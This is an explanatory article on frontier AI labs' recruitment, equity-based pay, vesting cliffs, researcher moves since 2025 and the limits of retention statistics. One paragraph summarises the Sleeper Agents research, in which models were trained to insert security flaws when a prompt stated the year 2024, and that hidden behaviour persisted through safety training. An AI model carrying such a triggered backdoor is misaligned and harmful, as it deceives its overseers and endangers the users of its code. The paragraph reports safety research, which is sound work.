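# Hiring booms and researcher movement at frontier AI labs, and their effects on research culture

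## How frontier AI labs recruit, pay and keep researchers

A frontier lab is a company, or a division of one, that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of ability. Very few organisations can afford this, and they recruit from a small pool of people who have trained such models before. Since 2025 they have competed for those people with pay packages that reach hundreds of millions of dollars, according to some press reports, and many researchers have moved between labs or left to found companies. Some managers and researchers defend very high pay for a few people, while others think it divides colleagues who need to work together. They also disagree about whether movement spreads knowledge through the field or pushes companies to hide it, and about where AI safety researchers can do the most good.

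### The labs and their work

The best-known frontier labs are American: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, whose Google DeepMind division makes Gemini; Meta; and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* notes that xAI now belongs to Musk's rocket firm, SpaceX. The term "frontier lab" is loose enough to include Meta, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* described in July 2025 as still trying to build a model that could compete with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot also train advanced models, but most of the public evidence on pay concerns the American labs.

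Research scientists at these companies oversee the training of large general-purpose models, adjust the models afterwards and make them easier for developers to build into products, according to Kopytoff (2025) in *The first big winners in the race to create AI superintelligence*. Much of this is capability research, which aims to make models able to do more. For example, OpenAI trained its reasoning models to work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering, which made them much better at mathematics and programming. Jason Wei and Hyung Won Chung, who worked on these models, were among the people Meta hired in 2025, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*.

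Safety research aims to make models behave as intended, or to find out whether they do. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The hidden behaviour persisted after the standard safety training of the time. Such experiments need people who can train large language models and interpret the results, so a lab can often employ the same person on safety or capabilities research.

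### What a pay package contains

For a sought-after researcher, salary is usually a small part of the pay package. Most of the value comes as an equity grant, meaning shares in the company or rights to shares.

Company filings show that equity made up roughly two-thirds of staff costs at both Anthropic and OpenAI's British subsidiary. Anthropic reported staff costs of $1.7 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or about $107,000 per employee per month, as Kabir (2026) calculates in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*. Equity accounted for $1.1 billion of the total, spread over 5,300 staff, according to 杨 (2026) in *Anthropic 人力成本曝光*. OpenAI's British subsidiary reported about £87 million in wages and £168 million in share awards for an average of 110 employees in 2025, according to *OpenAI英国员工去年人均薪酬逾230万英镑 近七成为股权奖励* (2026) on the Chinese financial site 东方财富网.

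These averages cover all employees, so they are a poor guide to what any one researcher earns. The equity figures are also accounting costs. Under the usual rules, a company values shares on the day it grants them and spreads that cost over the years in which the employee earns them. The shares may be worth far more or far less by the time the employee can sell them.

A signing bonus is a one-off payment for joining. It often compensates a recruit for equity lost by leaving the previous employer, and contracts commonly require repayment if the person soon leaves again. Press reports tend not to distinguish signing bonuses from whole pay packages. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta was offering his staff "$100 million signing bonuses". According to the Chinese commentator 宁明亮Seerning (2026), in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, a Meta spokesman, Andy Stone, denied that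 anyone had received such a bonus and described the figure as a sum of different kinds of pay. The difference matters to recipients, who can keep cash but may have to stay for years to collect equity. Labs also pay retention bonuses to existing staff, and OpenAI's reportedly reached $1.5 million.

An equity grant vests, or becomes the employee's own, over a set period, commonly four years. Many companies add an initial waiting period, called a cliff, during which nothing vests. Under the usual one-year cliff, the first quarter of the grant vests after twelve months, according to Walker (2025), in *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*. OpenAI cut its cliff to six months in April 2025 and told staff that December that it would abolish it, according to Nusca (2025), in *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. The stated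 purpose was to let new staff take risks without fearing dismissal before their first shares vested. xAI reportedly made a similar change in the summer of 2025.

### A $40 million grant, worked through

Suppose a lab grants a researcher 400,000 shares worth $100 each, or $40 million in total. The shares vest in equal monthly parts over four years. With a one-year cliff, the first twelve parts vest together at the end of month twelve. The table shows what the researcher keeps, before tax, if the share price stays at $100 and if it triples.

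| When the researcher leaves | Shares kept | Value at $100 | Value at $300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 11 months, one-year cliff | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| After 11 months, no cliff | 91,667 | $9.2 million | $27.5 million |
| After 12 months, either rule | 100,000 | $10 million | $30 million |
| After 4 years, either rule | 400,000 | $40 million | $120 million |

Under the cliff, someone who leaves after eleven months forfeits the whole grant, worth $40 million at the original share price or $120 million if the price has tripled. Staying one more month would have earned them only a quarter of it, or 100,000 shares, and the rest would have required three more years of work.

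An option is a right to buy a share later at a fixed price. If the researcher held options to buy 400,000 shares at $100 each and the share price tripled from $100 to $300, the gain would be $80 million once all the options had vested, because the researcher would still have to pay $100 per share. If the price instead halved to $50, the options would have no value on exercise, while 400,000 actual shares would still be worth $20 million.

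A rising share price also makes researchers harder to hire away. After two years, the researcher in the example has 200,000 unvested shares, worth $60 million at $300 each. A rival would have to offer that much just to make up for the lost shares, before adding any incentive to move. The lab gets this protection without granting more shares, but the protection shrinks if the share price falls.

The amount in the example is within the range of current rumours. In November 2026, *Anthropic开出2.7亿天价疯抢CS本科生！OpenAI迎史上最惨一周* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, relayed the investor Jason Calacanis's podcast claim that a new computer science graduate had been offered $40 million in equity over four years. The headline named Anthropic as the bidder. The claim is unconfirmed.

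### Selling the shares

Staff at listed companies such as Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, can sell vested shares on the stock exchange outside certain restricted periods, so the shares are close to cash. Staff at an unlisted company usually have to wait for a tender offer, in which the company arranges for buyers to buy shares from eligible employees at a set price. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* described one such plan in February 2026. By June, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had cashed out $14 billion, according to Wilson's *AI liquidity* (2026).

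People who leave between these opportunities can own valuable shares that they cannot sell. Andrew Ho left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months to found a company that sells training data. He told Roytburg (2026), in *'I'm just stuck'*, that he held about $700,000 in shares he could not sell until the end of a lock-up period following OpenAI's listing. Under a one-year cliff, he would probably have left with no shares. He advised his former colleagues to sell in tender offers if they could, because he thought the price could plausibly fall by half. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that OpenAI is now expected to list in 2027.

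A lock-up bars insiders from selling their shares for a period after a company lists. Anthropic, which listed on 19 November 2026, chose to lift its lock-up in stages. *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'* (Dina, 2026) reports that staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) gives the next release date as 15 December, with others to follow over about a year. The shares sold at $83 in the offering, opened at $111.50 and closed the next day at $88.30, so an employee's shares could lose about a fifth of their value in two days of trading.

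Anthropic's 13.4 billion shares were worth about $1.1 trillion at the offering price, roughly three times the valuation in February's plan. The price per share rose by less than that because the company had issued new shares in the meantime, but the tripling in the worked example is plausible.

### How researchers change employer

In a direct hire, the simplest way to recruit, a lab makes an offer, the researcher resigns, and the old employer may make a counter-offer. Microsoft hired more than 20 researchers and engineers from Google this way in 2025. Some contracts contain non-compete clauses, which bar departing employees from joining a rival for a set time, though California law voids most of them.

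Other researchers leave to start companies, as the former OpenAI staff who founded Anthropic did. A founder gives up unvested equity in the old lab for a large share of a company whose value is much less certain. Founders can later take a job at a large lab again. Andrew Tulloch co-founded Thinking Machines Lab with Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief. He turned down an offer from Meta, then accepted a job there a few months later.

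Some researchers move through a licence-and-hire deal, in which a large firm pays to license a start-up's technology and also hires its founders and many of its researchers. The start-up continues with the remaining staff. On 2 August 2024 Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, announced such a deal with Google. Google took a non-exclusive licence to its language-model technology and hired part of the research team, along with the founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had both previously worked at Google. The Wall Street Journal later reported that Google paid about $2.7 billion.

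Such a deal can be quicker for the buyer than an acquisition and may avoid the review that competition authorities give to mergers. But in September 2024 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Microsoft's hiring of most of the staff of Inflection, another AI start-up, did count as a merger, although it let the deal stand. These deals also carry a risk for employees who stay behind. In an ordinary acquisition the buyer pays for the start-up's shares, and staff who own some usually receive part of the money. A licence fee goes to the company, so staff benefit only if the company passes it on, and ordinary employees' options can become worthless. Meta used a related structure in June 2025, when it invested $14.3 billion in the data-labelling firm Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang.

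### Research culture, and how outsiders can check it

Research culture here means the rules a lab follows in practice about what staff may publish, who shares results with whom, who chooses the problems, and who can object. People outside the lab can find some evidence of each.

Publication is the easiest aspect of research culture to follow. Outsiders can compare a lab's number of papers with its number of researchers, and can check what its model reports omit. In its March 2023 report on GPT-4, for instance, OpenAI withheld the model's size and training method. A drop in papers is harder to interpret, since the lab may have tightened its publication rules or moved staff to product work. To study internal sharing, outsiders can use author lists to see which teams work together, but only where the work led to a paper. Court records and accounts from former staff can fill some of the gap.

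Job advertisements, team closures and changes in the subjects of papers give clues about who chooses the research problems. The amount of computing time each project receives would be better evidence, but labs rarely publish it. To judge whether staff can object, an outsider can look for contract terms that restrict criticism, complaint procedures, and above all decisions that changed after staff protested. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reported in October 2026 that elite researchers were leading a revolt inside their own companies, but this could mean either that staff felt safe to speak or that quieter methods had failed.

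Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) provides for a special class of shares for employees other than the founders, which can vote only on limited matters. A single share held by the founders' company carries 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally. Employees can also vote any ordinary Class A shares they own, but they cannot outvote the founders.

### Pay gaps and status divisions

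A pay gap is a difference in pay between people in the same lab who do similar work. A status division is a formal or visible ranking of groups by access, resources or standing. The two often occur together, as in accounts of Meta's 2025 hiring, but either can exist alone.

A pay gap can arise between researchers of equal status simply because they joined at different times. If two researchers join the same team a year apart, each with a $40 million share grant, and the share price triples in between, the earlier recruit might receive 400,000 shares and the later one 133,333. At the new price, the first grant is worth $120 million and the second $40 million, even though both researchers have the same title and computing budget, attend the same meetings, and were never judged to differ in ability. A lab could also create a status division without a pay gap by paying two groups on the same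 scale but letting only one use its newest unreleased model and giving that group priority for computing time. Equal pay would not resolve the other group's complaint about access.

### From universities to the 2025 boom

When Google started its Google Brain team under Andrew Ng in 2011, most people with the relevant skills worked in universities, so companies recruited there. In 2013 Google bought a tiny firm formed by the neural-network researcher Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students at the University of Toronto, and Facebook, now Meta, hired Yann LeCun of New York University to lead a new AI laboratory. Google bought the London company DeepMind in 2014. The New York Times estimated DeepMind's staff costs at around $345,000 per employee, well above ordinary software pay. Top pay had reached about $500,000 a year by 2017, when Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind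 today's language models.

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, competition for staff shifted towards people who had already built large language models. Pay for top-level software engineers passed $700,000, according to one report from around 2023. Pasricha reported in *Pro Weekly* that OpenAI had grown to 770 employees, from 375 that February, and Anthropic to 300, from 85 at the start of the year.

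Pay rose sharply in the 2025 hiring boom, at least for the few star researchers whom several labs wanted at once. WIRED reported that Meta's best offers reached $300 million over four years, which is about 150 times the top annual pay of 2017. Rivals responded with larger equity grants and shorter vesting, and by poaching researchers in return. Labs also hired many people besides the stars. Anthropic's staff grew fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026.

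## Where researchers have moved since 2025, and how far the counts can be trusted

Frontier labs rarely publish how many researchers they hire and lose, so outsiders count moves from online profiles, mainly on LinkedIn, where people enter their own jobs and dates. Most of the figures in the press come from SignalFire, an American venture capital company, and Zeki Data, a British data company. Both put Anthropic ahead of its rivals. The size of its lead is much less certain, because the usual measures also depend on how large a lab is and how fast it is hiring.

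### Retention before the boom

SignalFire's *State of Tech Talent Report* (May 2025) gave two-year retention rates of 80% for Anthropic, 78% for Google DeepMind, 67% for OpenAI and 64% for Meta. A two-year retention rate is the share of people hired in a given period who still work for the company two years later. SignalFire left out labs that had not operated throughout 2023 and 2024, such as xAI and DeepSeek. The rates cover all employees, not only researchers. Meta's rate covers the entire company because LinkedIn does not list its AI division separately, so it mostly describes people who do not work on AI research.

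Anthropic's 80% retention rate is based on a small group, which TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* describes as people hired between 2021 and early 2023. Pasricha reported that Anthropic had 85 employees at the start of 2023, so the group was probably not much larger than a hundred. At that size, the two-point lead over DeepMind amounts to about two people. Chance alone would commonly shift an 80% rate by about four points in either direction, so the 13-point lead over OpenAI is harder to dismiss. But a start-up's first employees are unusual, and often friends of the founders. None of Anthropic's co-founders had quit by January 2026, according to Sources' *Thinking Machines is nothing without its people*.

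SignalFire's retention rates describe the market before the boom, although writers have often used them to describe the boom. Someone hired in early 2023 completed a second year in early 2025, a few months before Meta began its summer recruiting drive. Some writers also changed what the figures measure. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, gave 80% as the rate for employees "hired over the last two years", most of whom had joined less than two years earlier. The Next Web's *Meta has hired five founding members of Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines Lab* (2026) presented OpenAI's rate for all staff as a rate for researchers.

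SignalFire has not updated the numbers. Its June 2026 *State of Talent Report* covers only the mix of jobs at the labs. For example, 9.2% of staff work in human resources and recruiting, and 5.1% work in finance. The report again leaves out Meta's AI division.

SignalFire's 2025 report also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. Between DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour. SignalFire invests in start-ups and uses the same database to help them recruit, so it has a commercial reason to publicise a young company that wins staff from larger ones. The report does not list Anthropic among SignalFire's notable investments.

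### Hires for each departure

An arrivals-to-departures ratio is the number of people a lab hired divided by the number who left in the same period. Zeki calculated this ratio for research and advanced-engineering staff, using public information to follow 20,900 people at ten companies. It counted research scientists, research engineers, machine-learning engineers and similar staff, and excluded managers, executives and interns. Nolan (2026) published the results in August in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*.

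DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. For 2025, the ratio was 3 at Meta, 5.7 at OpenAI and 22 at Anthropic. Of the people who left DeepMind in the twelve months before the analysis, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. In 2022–23 DeepMind made 49% of the hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, but by 2025–26 its share was down to 18.6%.

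The first and last figures in DeepMind's series may be unreliable. Zeki compiled its data in August 2026, so the last figure covers only part of the third quarter. The series starts in the second quarter of 2023, when Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory. If Zeki counted Brain staff who changed the employer on their profiles as new arrivals, the starting ratio of 12 is too high and the fall since then looks steeper than it was.

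SignalFire calculated a similar ratio for engineers in August 2025, reporting in *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025) that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were each hiring two to three engineers for every one who left. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) reported that Meta's ratio was about two over the previous year.

| Lab | Two-year retention, all staff (SignalFire, May 2025) | Engineers hired per engineer lost (SignalFire, August 2025) | Research and advanced-engineering staff hired per one lost (Zeki, in Nolan) |
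|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 2 to 3 | 22 (2025) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 2 to 3 | 5.7 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | no separate figure | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| Meta | 64% (entire company) | about 2 | 3 (2025) |

For Anthropic, Zeki's ratio is at least seven times SignalFire's, although the periods overlap. The two firms counted different jobs, and Anthropic may retain its researchers much better than its other engineers. Still, a gap that wide is a reason not to treat either ratio as precise. Job titles may explain some of the gap. Zeki's list of research roles includes "members of technical staff", a title that Anthropic and OpenAI give to many kinds of engineer. A DeepMind employee with the same duties might have the title "software engineer" and so fall outside the list.

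Zeki also reported that DeepMind had a net loss of specialists in language models and in models that handle images and sound as well as text. These specialists made up 19.2% of the people who left in the previous year and 15.6% of those who joined. But DeepMind was hiring more people than it lost. If it hired two people for each one who left, it would have gained about 31 specialists for every 19 or so it lost, and their number would have grown even as their share of the staff shrank. DeepMind would have lost specialists overall only if it had hired fewer than about 1.2 people for each departure.

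### The longer record, 2010 to 2022

In *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tracked AI job moves over a longer period and compared them with moves in other work, which helps show whether such shifts are unusual. They used about 535 million job records from 58 countries, collected by the data company Revelio Labs, and classed a job as AI-related if its title or description contained any of 213 terms. When someone left such a job for one at a different company, they counted an AI move in the year the new job began. They did the same for all other jobs. The study covers moves between listed companies within the United States, within Europe and within Southeast Asia.

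Li and colleagues used the Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly incoming workers were spread across companies. It is 0 when every company receives the same number and approaches 1 when a single company receives nearly everyone. It equals the average difference in workers received between two companies picked at random, divided by twice the average number received. If three companies hire one person each and a fourth hires 37, the coefficient is 0.675.

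The coefficient for AI moves rose from 0.602 in 2010 to 0.785 in 2022, while the coefficient for other jobs stayed near 0.885. Hiring for AI jobs therefore became more concentrated but remained less concentrated than hiring for other jobs. The tenth of companies that received the most AI workers took 55.8% of them in 2010 and 73% in 2022. Part of the rise in concentration may reflect growth in the field. When there are few AI workers to hire, most companies that hire any take on one or two, which makes the distribution look even.

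A company's earlier hiring also helped it hire more. The study estimates that a US company that had already recruited twice as many AI workers as another could expect to hire about 2.06 times as many new ones, compared with 1.95 times for other jobs, which is a small advantage. The advantage was larger in Southeast Asia, where the estimate for AI jobs was about 2.4 times.

The leading companies nevertheless changed often. Li and colleagues ranked companies with PageRank, which scores a company highly if it recruits from others that also score highly, and treated the top tenth as central to the market. In the United States, 72.6% of these companies were still in the top tenth a year later, compared with 90.5% in the network for other jobs. The figures were 66.9% and 91% for Europe, and 32% and 79.8% for Southeast Asia. Some of the difference probably arises because the AI rankings are based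 on few job changes, so a few extra hires can move a company a long way up. Even so, companies have lost leading positions more easily in AI hiring than in hiring for other jobs, so DeepMind's recent losses have precedents.

The series ends before the boom, partly because the records of job moves become less complete after 2022. It also leaves out the companies that matter most to the boom, because OpenAI and Anthropic were not listed and DeepMind's staff count as Alphabet's. The ten most central American companies in 2022 included Walmart and General Motors, so the study describes a much wider group of workers than the people who train frontier models.

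### The main moves, from mid-2025 to August 2026

The best-documented evidence of the hiring boom is a list of well-known people who changed jobs. In the summer of 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made personal offers to researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apple, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic's quiet edge in the AI talent war*. People also left Meta, including Yann LeCun, who departed in November 2025 and founded his own company.

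Thinking Machines Lab gained and then lost staff within about a year. Mira Murati had built a team of about 60 by the time of early public reports on the company in 2025, and had hired 20 of them from OpenAI before she announced the company that February, as Nolan wrote, citing Reuters. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder, left for Meta in October 2025. Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz returned to OpenAI in January 2026. Fidji Simo, an OpenAI executive, said the hires had been "in the works for several weeks", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati’s AI Startup* (2026). In March, Devendra Chaplot left for xAI and Joshua Gross left for Meta.

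By April, Meta had hired five of the founding group, OpenAI three and xAI one. The Next Web concluded that Murati had lost most of the team she built the company around, but those nine people were 15% of a 60-person staff. The two descriptions suggest very different amounts of change, though both can be fair, since a start-up may depend heavily on a few founders.

Several researchers with long records at other labs moved in the following months. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, joined Anthropic's pre-training team on 19 May. 钛媒体's *三天内连失两位传奇* (2026) cited his move to argue that Google had become its rivals' main source of talent, though it noted that he had never worked at Google.

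Google itself lost researchers in June. Noam Shazeer, who co-led work on Gemini, announced on 17 June that he was joining OpenAI. He had returned to Google through the Character.AI deal less than two years earlier (Reuters, *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI*, 2026). On 19 June, John Jumper announced that he was leaving for Anthropic. Jumper had shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, who also worked on AlphaFold, soon followed him.

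Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) distinguished the moves of Shazeer and Jumper, who went directly from one leading lab to another, from others in the same period. Axios treated the chip company Nvidia's hiring of the team behind Essential AI as the expected consolidation of start-ups. Zoph left OpenAI again, and neither side had explained why. A count of departures would not separate these cases, and it would include Zoph twice within six months, once when he left Thinking Machines for OpenAI and once when he left OpenAI.

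On 5 August Google announced that Jeff Dean, DeepMind's chief scientist, was leaving after 27 years. He founded Discovery Loop with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. The company aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. According to Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, Alphabet is a founding investor and will supply computing power. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote in a note to staff, published as *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, that Google would continue to work with the founders. Google has lost four employees but will share in any success they have, which was not true when Shazeer went to OpenAI.

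The same day, Demis Hassabis gave up his post as DeepMind's chief executive to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, took over daily operations. Peers, in *What Google’s AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession*, argued that the change meant little because Kavukcuoglu had already been running them. Less prominent employees also left, and Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported that some had publicly said they resigned over Google's agreement with the Pentagon.

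Such a list cannot show how common moving is, because reporters write about a Nobel laureate who changes employer but seldom about the thousands of researchers who stay. AlphaFold is a useful test because there is a full list of the people involved. Zeki found that 13 of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 named authors had left DeepMind since it was published in 2021, so 55% were still there after five years. At the technology companies in SignalFire's August 2025 study, just over 52% of engineers stayed for four years. The comparison favors DeepMind, since the authors had already worked there for some time when the paper appeared, and people who have stayed a while are less likely to leave. But it suggests that the AlphaFold team, despite its famous departures, has not broken up unusually fast.

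### How fast hiring raises the ratio

Two hypothetical labs each have 1,000 researchers. In one quarter, 25 people leave each lab. The first lab hires 50 people and the second hires 550.

| | First lab | Second lab |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers at the start | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Departures | 25 | 25 |
| Hires | 50 | 550 |
| Hires per departure | 2 | 22 |
| Share who left | 2.5% | 2.5% |

The ratios match Zeki's figures for DeepMind and Anthropic, yet researchers at the two imaginary labs are equally likely to leave. If the second lab had enough staff and cut hiring to 50 a quarter, its ratio would fall from 22 to 2 with no increase in resignations.

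DeepMind's fall from 12 hires per departure to 2 could likewise have come from slower hiring or more departures. Suppose that for every 1,000 researchers it employed, DeepMind at first hired 300 and lost 25 each quarter. The ratio would fall to 2 if hiring dropped to 50, which would mean slower growth, or if departures rose to 150, which would mean losing 15% of its researchers every quarter. DeepMind's smaller share of hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa is consistent with slower hiring, but that share could also have shrunk because its rivals hired more.

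However, growth does not seem to account for all of Anthropic's lead. Zeki also estimated that since 2022 the research and engineering staff had grown by about 152% a year at Anthropic, 97% at OpenAI and 27% at DeepMind. Combining these rates with the 2025 ratios gives a rough estimate of departures. At Anthropic's growth rate and ratio of 22 hires per departure, a lab that starts the year with 1,000 researchers would hire about 1,592 and lose 72. At OpenAI's growth rate and ratio, it would hire about 1,176 and lose 206. As a share of the average number of researchers during the year, departures would be about 4% at Anthropic's rates and 14% at OpenAI's.

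The estimate assumes that each lab grew in 2025 at its average rate since 2022, which may be wrong. It also doesn't account for how long people have been in their jobs. In the example based on Anthropic, more than 60% of the researchers at the end of the year would have joined that year. Recruits rarely leave in their first months, especially if they would lose their shares by leaving before a vesting cliff. As growth slows and more of the staff pass those early months, the departure rate may rise even if the lab hasn't become a worse place to work.

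DeepMind's departures are harder to estimate this way, because its ratio of 2 comes from part of one quarter and its growth rate from a period of years.

### How size distorts the flow between two labs

The flow between two labs has a different problem, because it also depends on their relative sizes. Suppose a large lab employs 4,000 researchers and a small one 500, and each year 2% of the researchers at each lab move to the other. The large lab loses 80 people and gains 10, so the flow is 8 to 1 in favour of the small lab, although researchers at both labs are equally likely to move. If the small lab grew to 4,000 researchers and the rates stayed the same, the flow would be even.

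SignalFire described its 8 to 1 figure in terms of how likely engineers were to move, so it may have already adjusted for the sizes of the labs, but its notes on method do not include the calculation. If the figure is a plain count of moves, size probably explains part of it, because OpenAI reached 770 employees in 2023, when Anthropic had 300. Dividing 8 by the ratio between those two numbers gives about 3 to 1, which would still be a clear preference for Anthropic, though a much weaker one. SignalFire cautioned that DeepMind's "larger, tenured team" made some of its imbalance with Anthropic unsurprising.

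Where researchers go also depends on how many jobs each lab has open. A lab that more than doubles its research staff in a year has more jobs to offer than one growing by a quarter. Zeki found that 25% of those who left DeepMind went to Anthropic and 14% to OpenAI, but openings affect these figures, so they do not show how many would have chosen each lab if both had made them offers.

Nearly 70 technical staff left ByteDance's Seed team, which builds its foundation models, within a year, and observers began to describe an exodus. Tech星球's *字节腾讯阿里AI人才大迁徙* (2026) quoted a headhunter, identified as Allen, who thought the exodus was largely an illusion because ByteDance employs so many AI staff that many are bound to leave. The article does not give the Seed team's size, so readers cannot tell what share of the team left.

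### Missing and misdated moves

Online profiles are also an imperfect record of who moved and when, because some researchers have no public profile and others update theirs months after changing jobs or leave the dates vague. Zeki acknowledged that it may undercount people in research roles because it uses public information. The company also has an interest in how its data are received, since it advertises its dataset as the most accurate of its kind and uses it to predict which technology companies will innovate (Zeki Data, 2025).

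Late updates affect the counts for recent periods most, since some departures and arrivals have not yet appeared. If new recruits announce their jobs promptly but people who resign wait until they start elsewhere, a lab will at first seem to have lost fewer people than it did. In that case, even a ratio of 2 for DeepMind in the third quarter of 2026 would be too favourable.

Non-compete clauses can add to the delay. Nolan reported in 2025 that DeepMind has held some researchers to clauses lasting six to twelve months, during which they receive their normal salary but do no work. Someone who stopped work at DeepMind in September 2025 might not start at Anthropic until September 2026. Depending on how that person fills in a profile, a count could place the departure in either year, or record them as having left DeepMind without taking another job.

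Researchers also tend to move in groups, as Jumper's colleagues did, so a single decision can produce several departures. If a lab hires 50 people in a quarter and would otherwise lose 25, the departure of a team of five lowers its ratio of hires to departures from 2 to about 1.7, which could look like the start of a trend.

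## The case for paying a few researchers far more than the rest

Mark Zuckerberg made the fullest public case for very unequal pay in 2025, while defending Meta's offers. The median research scientist at Meta earned about $400,000 a year, according to *Mark Zuckerberg is determined to build an AI superteam* (Lutz, 2025). WIRED's figure was $300 million over four years, or $75 million a year, which is almost 190 times the median.

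### Small teams with large computing budgets

Zuckerberg's argument starts from the claim that some researchers add far more to a frontier model than others. He told investors in July 2025 that hundreds or thousands of people could usefully work on Instagram or Meta's advertising system, because each could test a separate improvement without understanding the whole. For frontier research he wanted "the smallest group that can hold the whole thing in their head" (Meta, *Second Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call*, 2025). He applied this to pay in an interview with The Information that month, saying "There's just an absolute premium for the best and most talented people" (quoted by M.G. Siegler in *Meta’s AI Relativity Theory*). In June 2026 he was still saying that a dozen or a couple of dozen researchers were enough for a breakthrough (Çıtak, *Zuckerberg says small elite teams can drive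 major AI breakthroughs*, 2026).

He also argued that a good researcher is worth more when there is more computing power to direct. Before a large training run, researchers have to choose the model's size, data mix and training method. A choice that cuts training costs by 1% saves $10,000 on a $1 million run and $10 million on a $1 billion run. Zuckerberg promised recruits more computing power per researcher than any rival could offer, and told The Information that the cost of recruiting them was "still quite small compared to the overall investment".

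Very few people have experience of the largest training runs. Industry insiders estimate that fewer than 1,000 people worldwide are qualified to build the most advanced language models, according to Goldman (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg has an AI talent problem*. A headhunter in China told the Chinese outlet 智能涌现 that about 200 people there could lead large-scale pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a model. The outlet's article, *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, explains that researchers call the many choices behind a successful model its "recipe". They learn the recipe largely through failed experiments, and one wrong choice can cost a company far more than several researchers' annual pay. ByteDance reportedly paid more than 10 million yuan a year to Zhou Chang, who joined in 2024 and had led work at Alibaba on models that handle images and sound. 智能涌现 credits him with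 rapid progress that led to ByteDance's video model, Seedance, though nobody can know how far the existing team would have got without him.

The case also depends on the claim that rivals will hire these people if a lab does not pay them enough. After Meta's offers, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that executives were "recalibrating" pay, according to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*. OpenAI's spending on share awards had already grown more than fivefold in 2024, to $4.4 billion, so Meta was joining an existing competition. Zuckerberg also thought Meta had little time to train its own experts. He told The Information that the company should act as if superintelligence (AI that surpasses people at everything) would arrive within two to three years.

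### Why small differences can lead to very unequal pay

The economist Sherwin Rosen explained in 1981 how a slightly better performer can earn far more than a rival. In a passage quoted by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, he observed that incomes differ greatly between the first and second ranks of a profession, although most consumers "would have difficulty detecting more than minor differences" in the performers' work.

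One reason top performers can earn far more than others is that several mediocre performances do not add up to one excellent one. Rosen argues in *The Economics of Superstars* that if a surgeon saved 10% more lives than other surgeons, most patients would pay more than 10% extra. But a surgeon can operate on only one patient at a time, so other surgeons still find work. A singer, however, can sell one recording to a million people with about the same effort as selling it to a thousand. When the best performer can serve most of the market, even a slight advantage is worth a great deal.

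An AI lab's computing budget corresponds to the singer's audience. The table compares a researcher who raises the value of any budget by 0.3% with another who raises it by 0.2%.

| Budget | Added by the better researcher | Added by the other | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $300,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| $10 billion | $30 million | $20 million | $10 million |
| $70 billion | $210 million | $140 million | $70 million |

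The better researcher's pay depends on who else is bidding. If one lab has $70 billion to spend and the next largest has $10 billion, the richer lab may need to pay the better researcher only about $10 million more than the other researcher, because no rival would pay a larger premium. If two labs each have $70 billion, competition could push the premium towards $70 million. Top pay can therefore jump when several companies build enormous data centres at once, even if nobody's ability has changed.

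Rosen's account helps Zuckerberg's case because it applies even if the star is not a genius. But it requires labs to know which of two similar researchers is better, which is hard to establish.

### What is known about the offers

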